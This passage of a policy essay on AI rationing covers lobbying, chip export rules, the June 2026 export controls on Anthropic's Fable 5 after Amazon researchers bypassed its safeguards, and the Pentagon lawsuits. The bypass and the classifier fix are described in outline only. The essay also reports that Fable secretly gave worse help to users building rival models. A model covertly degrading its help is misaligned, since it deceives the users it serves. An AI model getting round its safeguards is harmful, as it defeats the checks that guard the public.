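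Others in the industry cared more about having clearer rules than about having fewer. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported regulation but said it was hard to build a business around "a moving target". Dan Shipper, the head of an AI subscription service, thought the government's involvement was important if it could balance safety with broad access. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, saw a problem even with clear rules, because developers could train their models to do well on whatever tests the rules specified.

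So the president's allies were not united against rationing. Sacks would have been satisfied if officials had stopped holding models back, while Pincus could have accepted a delay if he had known its length in advance. The developers had begun by cooperating. In May, sources at the leading companies told Axios that working with the White House was a way "to avoid more draconian steps", and Anthropic later circulated its own draft bill in Congress. When companies lobby for a mild scheme because they fear a harsher one, they can make the mild scheme more stable.

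### A chip rule that fell before it took effect

Computer chips provide a fuller case, because the government published a formal rationing scheme and then withdrew it. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost without limit.
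- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none.
- All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington, and data-centre operators that met security conditions could import more.

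Chip makers and cloud companies attacked the rule at once. Oracle had campaigned against it before publication, calling the plan one of the most destructive ever for American technology. Nvidia complained that officials had written it in secret and that it would weaken America's lead. In February 2025 Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the quotas for middle-tier countries, warning that they would otherwise turn to China. Several governments in that tier also objected.

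Anthropic took the other side, urging the administration in April to keep the controls and tighten parts of them. Nvidia publicly accused it of exaggerating chip smuggling. In the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), the conservative activist Jon Decker counted Anthropic's support for chip export bans among its attempts to "pull the ladder up" on newer companies. Nvidia's self-interest was at least as plain, since the rule limited its sales.

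The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would burden companies, stifle innovation and insult friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. These reasons closely matched the industry's objections. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, and agreements to supply chips to Saudi and Emirati projects followed. The administration had replaced published quotas with country-by-country negotiations.

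The case fits poorly with premise 2, which attributes instability to official discretion. The tier rule had public criteria and exact numbers, and it still ended before its main provisions applied to anyone. But the officials who wrote it left office a week after they issued it, and their successors reversed many other Biden policies that no chip maker had lobbied against. The change of president might have ended the rule on its own, although the lobbying campaign probably sped up the decision and supplied the reasons for it.

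The Trump administration changed direction more than once on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and commitments it could no longer use. In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. Under a January 2026 rule, the government reviews licence applications for such chips case by case instead of usually refusing them.

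Nvidia's lobbying could explain this sequence, but so could two other considerations. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the H20 decision to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. Sacks argued that Chinese developers should depend on American chips, because a ban would help China's Huawei replace them. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia gained much less from the decision than it had expected.

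When Trump approved the older H200, he kept the ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. This contradicts a simple version of the argument, which predicts that controls on the best chips will fail first because sellers and buyers have the most to gain from ending them. Officials may have kept the ban because they also saw the greatest danger in the newest chips. By November 2026 Washington was tightening other controls, including those on Chinese companies' use of computing power overseas.

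### What the companies spend

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. Their filings for 2025, the last full year, show large increases:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.8m | about $3m |
| Anthropic | $0.7m | about $3m |
| Nvidia | $0.6m | about $5m |
| Meta | $24m | about $26m |

Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, so its total is not comparable with the others. The number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025.

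Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI and wants a single national policy, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards. By then Meta had committed about $65 million to its own groups, mainly for state elections.

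These sums rose while models were improving, as premise 4 predicts, but most of the increase came before the government rationed any model. Mythos appeared only in April 2026. In 2025 the companies were fighting over state AI laws and chip exports, and Nvidia had the largest proportional increase in the table in the year officials cut off some of its sales. Spending seems to have followed government actions and threats more closely than model capabilities. A better test would compare the developers' filings before and after April 2026, separating lobbying on access to models from other lobbying.

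The increases were also small compared with the stakes. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose by about 70% in 2025, but its revenue more than tripled, to over $13 billion, so lobbying fell to roughly 0.02% of revenue. In the earlier example, a campaign against a two-month delay could be worth $200 million, more than fifty times OpenAI's whole federal lobbying budget.

This may be partly because some of the most useful lobbying hardly appears in the filings. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his time at work on lobbying generally doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, and a phone call to a cabinet secretary costs almost nothing. Huang's meeting with Trump in July 2025 may have mattered more than Nvidia's entire lobbying budget for the year. If access to officials depends on a company's importance, spending figures will understate how strongly the largest companies contest a scheme.

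### Did pressure end the June restrictions?

The export controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 ended after 13. Either restriction could have ended this quickly because pressure succeeded or because a review finished.

CNBC's description of "weeks of intense negotiations" between Anthropic and the administration suggests pressure, although companies also negotiate over technical repairs. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had led to "significant progress". An official would write that after a successful review, but might also write it to make a retreat look orderly. The public campaign can't explain much of the first relaxation, because Sacks objected after the request to OpenAI became known on 25 June, and Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations the next day.

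The evidence for a review is better in OpenAI's case. When the preview began, the company already expected to widen access within weeks. Both sides expected this from the start, so it can't be the result of later lobbying, though OpenAI may have bargained for it beforehand.

Records of the tests would help to settle the question. If reviewers found a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic fixed it and the reviewers confirmed the fix before 30 June, the review would be a sufficient explanation. If the model came back with the same safeguards and no new test results, pressure would be more likely, though officials might instead have decided that their first estimate of the danger was wrong. The calendars and messages of Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross could show who contacted them and whether a decision changed soon afterwards.

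Comparing companies would also help test whether lobbying determines how long a review lasts. If it does, a developer with few political connections should wait longer than a well-connected one with an equally dangerous model. Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the Pentagon, waited five days longer than OpenAI. But Anthropic faced a legal order and OpenAI an informal request, so the difference is weak evidence that lobbying mattered.

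The industry's influence is easier to trace in the June executive order, because the earlier draft, the demand and the result are all known. The May draft set a 90-day review period, some in the industry pushed for less than 30 days, and the order set 30. The lobbying weakened the scheme but may also have helped it survive, because a developer has less to gain from defying a 30-day review than a 90-day one.

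## Using regulators against a rival

The lobbying over the June order concerned how long officials could hold back any developer's model. A company may also want officials to hold back one particular model made by a competitor. Suppose two developers sell to the same customers, and the weaker one loses $500 million a month once the stronger one releases a new model. The weaker developer could save $1 billion by finishing its own next model two months sooner, but it may not have the researchers and chips to do so. It would save the same amount if the government kept the competitor's model off the market for two months. A warning to officials that has a 1% chance of causing this delay is worth $10 million to the company.

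Amazon issued a warning before Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026. Because Amazon sells its own AI models, some observers suspected it of using regulators against a rival.

### Why raising a competitor's costs pays

Economists call the tactic raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the money later. A large company that does this loses money faster than its smaller victim. A company that raises a competitor's costs doesn't have to sell at a loss. The competitor sells less as soon as its costs go up, so the company can immediately charge more or take a larger share of the market, even if the competitor survives. The tactic may also cost the company almost nothing, as when it obtains a compulsory product standard that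 shuts out competitors.

The company profits if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a new rule adds $10 per unit to competitors' costs and $2 per unit to the company's. If the competitors' higher costs push the market price up by $6, the company earns $4 more on every unit it sells. If customers would stop buying rather than pay more, the price cannot rise and the company gains nothing.

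Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) point out in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that the same conditions apply whether a company acts privately or through the government. They suggest testing whether a rule could plausibly have raised a company's profits by burdening its competitors. If it could not, rent-seeking does not explain why the company wanted the rule. But the test cannot prove that a company was rent-seeking, because a rule that raises its profits may also protect the public.

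In *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, Baumol and Ordover (1985) worried that companies could use competition law itself against rivals. A company that cannot match a more efficient competitor can sue it for competing unfairly, and even a weak case may make the competitor more cautious. In the United States, a company that wins a private antitrust suit collects three times its losses, which adds to the incentive to sue. Critics complain that this encourages nuisance suits aimed at large settlements, according to the Cato Institute.

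### What companies may ask the government to do

Asking the government to act against a competitor is mostly legal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids many ways of excluding competitors, but the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. The Supreme Court has interpreted the act to avoid conflicting with that right. Lawyers call this interpretation the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two cases. *Enforcement Perspectives on the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* (Ohlhausen, Cooper and colleagues, 2006), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, explains both cases.

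In the Noerr case of 1961, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court ruled that their motive was irrelevant. It reasoned that if people could not petition the government when they stood to gain, officials would lose "a valuable source of information", and people would lose the right when it mattered most to them. The Pennington case of 1965 extended the protection to requests made to executive officials, such as a cabinet secretary.

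The protection does not cover shams. The Supreme Court set a demanding test for these in 1993, which the Heritage Foundation's *The FTC Takes on “Petitioning” of Government as an Anticompetitive Exclusionary Tactic* summarises. A lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and the company is using the process, rather than the outcome, to harm a competitor. For example, it is a sham for a company to file hopeless objections just to tie up a competitor's permit for a year. But if the company makes a reasonable case and persuades officials to refuse the permit, it has done nothing illegal under this test, even if it hoped to ruin the competitor.

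Courts disagree about whether companies that gain an advantage by lying to regulators are immune from antitrust claims. The FTC accused the oil company Unocal of telling California's regulators that its research on cleaner petrol was free for anyone to use, while it pursued patents on technology that the new rules would in effect require. The FTC thought this could have raised petrol costs in the state by more than $500 million a year. Unocal settled and agreed not to enforce the patents. But a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, later ruled that the drug company Merck had immunity even if it had deliberately misled the Food and Drug Administration about its mumps vaccine, and so delayed competing vaccines for years. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) supported the plaintiffs' request for the Supreme Court to hear the case, and their *Reply Brief in Support of Certiorari* (2025)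 argued that no other circuit agreed with the Third.

Under these rules it would be very hard to sue Amazon over its warning about Fable, whatever its motives. Amazon went to executive officials, who could have ignored the warning, and the harm to Anthropic came from the government's decision. The case would be stronger if Amazon had lied, but even the main outside critic of Amazon's findings disputes their importance, not their accuracy.

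### How the government removed Fable 5

Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials did not object, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The Commerce Department and its testing centre, CAISI, reportedly tested the model beforehand. Anthropic was "not told not to deploy", according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

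Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks on banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other developers.

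Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The companies' names and what they said are not public.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no further details. The models were still online when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

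The letter required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off every customer. If the report of the exchange is accurate, Lutnick knew that a rule about foreigners would make the models unavailable to Americans too.

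Officials distrusted Anthropic before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports named it SK Telecom, which denied any ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when asked, but the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have affected when the controls were imposed more than whether they were.

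### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks gave the administration's account in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that a trusted partner had found a way around the guardrails, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a failure of the guardrails as minor. Fortune (2026) reported that other officials had told Politico the controls were a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had acted to fix the problem or pause access.

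Anthropic had already given its side on the evening of 12 June, before Sacks posted his statement. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Applying the same standard to everyone, the company wrote, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

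Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, supports Anthropic on this point. She runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, got results through requests that any defender might make, and then did several steps by hand. She thinks a model should answer such requests from people who repair software. Anthropic gave her the report, but in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), she said that the company was not paying her.

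An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share details of those discussions. That wording suggests officials asked for advice, but Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the subject himself.

The evidence that the bypass gave attackers anything new is weak. The administration had a better argument, which did not depend on what this bypass revealed. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release without safeguards, and Fable is the same model with safeguards. If people could easily defeat them, the public would have something close to Mythos. Sacks made this argument in his statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a similar one. Mowshowitz noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a more substantial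 bypass, which Anthropic described in its documentation for Fable, and had reported progress towards one that would work for many kinds of request. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found such a general bypass, and that no developer could promise that nobody ever would.

It was also unclear what the government wanted. In his statement, Sacks asked Anthropic to block one technique, which it could do. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic could not guarantee that no one would find another technique.

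### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, and on Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The controls ended on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

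Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

The company also made promises that went well beyond the bypass. Besides giving officials early access to new models, it agreed to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, show them its threat reports before publication, set up teams to work on the government's priorities and supply computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale has four criteria:

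- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover it

The new classifier is evidence that a technical review, and not just political pressure, ended the controls, because Anthropic used it to fix a specific problem and CAISI tested the result. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a ban. The extra promises look more like terms of a settlement than fixes to the model.

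### Was it sabotage?

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $20 billion more. It also supplied much of Anthropic's computing power under a $100 billion commitment from April 2026, according to aicentral's *Investor and Informant*. Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out AI models, offered competing models that the export controls did not affect.

Amazon would have gained as a competitor only if Fable's customers had switched to Amazon's own models. They could also have switched to alternatives such as Anthropic's older Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 within a day of the ban, and its shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, though investors may have been reacting to the new model as well as the ban. Amazon also lost sales because its cloud customers could no longer use Fable.

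Amazon had a lot to lose as an investor in Anthropic. Even if its stake were worth only the $13 billion it had paid, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it $1.3 billion. The stake was probably worth much more, since Anthropic's latest funding round valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public, and the ban showed potential buyers that the government could shut down Anthropic's best product overnight.

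In *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn (2026) thinks the theories of commercial sabotage make little sense. He also rejects a theory that Amazon, Microsoft and Google conspired to become the only approved sellers of frontier models, on the grounds that they are best able to check customers' identities, though he thinks they could end up in that position anyway. This theory at least offers the companies a large enough gain to justify damaging an investment, but no evidence of a conspiracy has emerged.

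Jassy's call looks unplanned, which also counts against sabotage. But the account of it comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted it to look that way. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon's researchers had found the same behaviour in every frontier model they tested, including Amazon's own. If that is true, it would help to know whether Jassy told Bessent. If he did, he was warning the government about his own product too. Leaving it out would have given officials a misleading picture of Fable, whether or not he meant to.

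Amazon may have had more ordinary reasons to report the bypass. It hosts many companies' systems, so attacks on them would hurt its business. It would also have been in serious trouble if hackers had used the bypass and it then emerged that Amazon had known and kept quiet.

Sabotage seems unlikely in Amazon's case, but the other five callers may have had different interests. A developer with no stake in Anthropic would have had much more to gain from the ban than Amazon, and much less to lose. Nobody outside the government can judge the other callers' motives without knowing who they were.

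### Why officials can't go by motive

A developer's competitors are often best placed to find and report real dangers in its models, though they also have a reason to exaggerate them. They have the expertise and computing power to test the models, and a reason to look for faults that the developer would rather not find.

Suppose that one new model in ten has a serious flaw in its safeguards, and that a competitor finds and reports such a flaw 90% of the time. If a model has no serious flaw, an honest competitor still reports one 5% of the time, and a hostile competitor 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a serious flaw, and either competitor reports 90 of them. The honest competitor also reports 45 of the 900 sound models, so two-thirds of its reports are correct. The hostile one reports 450 of the sound models, so only one-sixth of its reports are correct.

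Now suppose that leaving a seriously flawed model on sale does $4 billion of harm, and that withdrawing any model for a few weeks costs $500 million. Officials should withdraw a model if the chance of a serious flaw is above one in eight. Before any report, the chance is one in ten, so they should leave the model on sale. A report from a competitor they know to be hostile raises the chance to one in six, so they should withdraw the model. Five out of six models withdrawn this way will have no serious flaw, but ignoring the reports would do more harm on average.

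Officials therefore gain more from checking a competitor's report than from working out its motive. If they have a test that is right 90% of the time, a hostile competitor's report has about a 64% chance of being right when the test supports it and about a 2% chance when it doesn't. In June, an obvious test was to try the same requests on other models. Anthropic said on the evening of the ban that it had confirmed other models had the same abilities. The government acted about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left it little time to run its own test.

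Acting on unchecked reports also makes later reports less useful. If companies learn that any warning will take a competitor's product off the market, they have a reason to send one even if they have found nothing wrong. If they report 90% of sound models as well as 90% of flawed ones, officials can't use their reports to tell which models are flawed.

### The accusation against Anthropic

Anthropic's critics had long accused it of using regulators in the same way. In October 2025 Sacks said it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture* argues that Anthropic invites the government to favour it over its competitors by describing AI as dangerous and itself as unusually responsible. Anthropic supported licences for powerful models after OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed them to Congress in 2023. In June 2026,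 when it was ahead, it called for the option of pausing frontier development, which could have preserved its lead. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic wanted any slowdown to be worldwide and would not pause alone.

Fable itself is better evidence, because Anthropic designed it to give worse help, without telling the user, to anyone building a competing frontier model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it did not want to speed up developers who might be less careful. After protests, it made the restriction visible. Ben Thompson of Stratechery concluded that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building such models. He also thinks its safety arguments are sincere, although they keep leading to policies that suit its business. Mises Wire likewise concedes that Amodei and others may truly believe AI threatens human civilisation.

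Some people found it ironic that Anthropic, which had asked for regulation, now objected to it. Anthropic replied that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the June order was not such a process. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI hired a few days later, similarly wrote that there are many ways to regulate and the administration had chosen a very bad one. This distinction rebuts the charge of hypocrisy, but a company can still want clear rules partly because they burden its competitors.

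Anthropic also asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules can still burden some companies more than others, as in Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard that only some can afford to meet. Before launching Fable, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. OpenAI and Google could do the same, but a small developer that had just caught up with them might not be able to.

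Under the test that Salop and colleagues proposed, Amazon looks less suspect than Anthropic. Amazon probably lost money on the ban, so profit is an unlikely motive for its warning. Anthropic could well profit from strict rules for frontier models, but that doesn't make its warnings false or insincere. Officials can check its claims about Mythos's hacking ability by testing the model.

### What a warning can achieve

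Whatever Jassy intended, a report Amazon made in a few phone calls helped to remove the flagship product of a competitor, one of the world's most valuable companies, in about a day. If a new model earns $1 billion a month, as in the earlier example, losing it for 18 days costs about $600 million. Lobbying for a general rule usually takes much longer and gives opponents time to organise. In the bidding model of Salop and colleagues, a company that wants a rule has to outbid the companies the rule would hurt. Here, Anthropic had at most a few hours to make its case before Lutnick's letter arrived.

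This supports premise 3, since a company can contest how access is allocated by prompting officials to act against a competitor. It provides little evidence about premise 4, because one episode cannot show whether companies will send more warnings as models become more valuable. Officials might also have asked for a test before acting if they had trusted Anthropic more.

The draft severity scale could make weak reports less effective. Its first criterion compares what a bypass makes possible with what existing tools can do, and on Anthropic's evidence Amazon's finding would have scored very low. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell models that compete with Anthropic's, are helping to write the scale. If they biased it against a competitor, they could face more legal risk than Amazon did for calling the Treasury. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to protect a company that had organised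 a campaign to keep a competitor's product out of a private association's standard, even though state and local governments routinely adopted that standard as law.

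## Taking the government to court

A court gives both sides time to argue their case, which Anthropic did not have in June. It also makes officials give their reasons and usually publishes its decision. A company that wins can get a restriction lifted even if the officials behind it still want it. But lawsuits could also make a rationing scheme more stable, if a ruling settles what officials may do and the losers stop fighting.

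The best evidence comes from Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon, which began in March 2026, a month before the company announced Mythos. The cases concern rationing in a broad sense, because officials had tried to stop every federal agency and military contractor from using Claude.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of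 enforcing on the Pentagon's systems.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the two bans. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

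Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

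Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives it a similar power but defines the risk more broadly. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

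### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and thought it did not apply to a company openly insisting on a contract term.

The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. By the summer, the government had fallen back on claiming that it could not trust Anthropic.

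Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth's post had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo complained of the company's hostility "through the press". The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Dario Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe he would have been close to a deal with a company he expected to sabotage the military.

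Lin also found that officials had given Anthropic no proper warning and no chance to respond, and had not seriously considered milder measures. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

Lin's treatment of Hegseth's post matters for AI rationing because officials in 2026 made many decisions by letter, telephone or social media. A court can normally review an agency's decision only once it is final and has legal consequences. The government argued that the post could not have had legal consequences because Hegseth had no authority to ban all commerce with Anthropic. Lin replied that he headed the department, had told companies to comply immediately and had never withdrawn the order. She reasoned that judicial review would have little point if the unlawfulness of an order prevented judges from reviewing it.

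### The appeals court's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. Katsas wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority gave "manipulate" a plain dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control with skill, which requires no bad motive.

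Anthropic repeated that it had no way to switch off an installed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had deceptive acts in mind, because the words next to "manipulate" in the act include "sabotage" and "maliciously". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

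| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Any control that could deny the product's function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Could officials act first and hear Anthropic later? | No | Yes |

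The different laws account for much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the wording of the laws can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which is a question of fact. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had not mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential term was enough to explain the exclusion.

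Each court may be right about the measures it examined. Anthropic's refusal is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but a poor one for why Hegseth told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. Only Lin had to rule on that order.

The courts also differed in how much they deferred to officials. Judges usually hesitate to overrule the government's predictions about national security, because officials have more information and expertise. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

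At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin's answer to this was that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of this kind, so its opacity was no reason to single out Anthropic. If opacity were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI developer it chose.

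This deference counts against premise 5, the claim that the forces holding a scheme in place do not grow as fast as the prize. The more powerful judges think a model is, the more reason they have to leave its control to officials. With a more powerful model, a company therefore has more to gain from suing but is less likely to win.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now,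 the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling has struck down the wider ban.

### Who can sue over a list

Anthropic easily showed that it had standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Hegseth had named Anthropic and told its customers to leave.

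Suppose instead that a bank wants early access to a model and doesn't get it. Under the export controls of June 2026, the bank could have blamed the government, because Lutnick's annex named the approved organisations. The trusted partner programme is harder to challenge, because the developer helps to choose the partners and might have left the bank out anyway. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts.

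The bank would have a stronger case if it had a document showing that officials had crossed out its name. Officials reportedly crossed several foreign companies off OpenAI's proposed list for GPT-5.6, but foreign companies outside the United States generally can't claim rights under the US Constitution.

### What export-control law keeps from the courts

A plaintiff with standing also needs a legal ground that a judge is allowed to consider. The Administrative Procedure Act provides one for most agency decisions by letting courts set aside those that ignore the evidence or skip a required procedure. Lin relied on the act for part of her ruling. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from this kind of review.

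The exemption rules out what looks like the best argument against the June controls, that weaker models on public sale could find the same flaws that Fable finds. A judge in an ordinary case could have asked whether Lutnick considered this, but a plaintiff in an export-control case can argue only that he violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave him.

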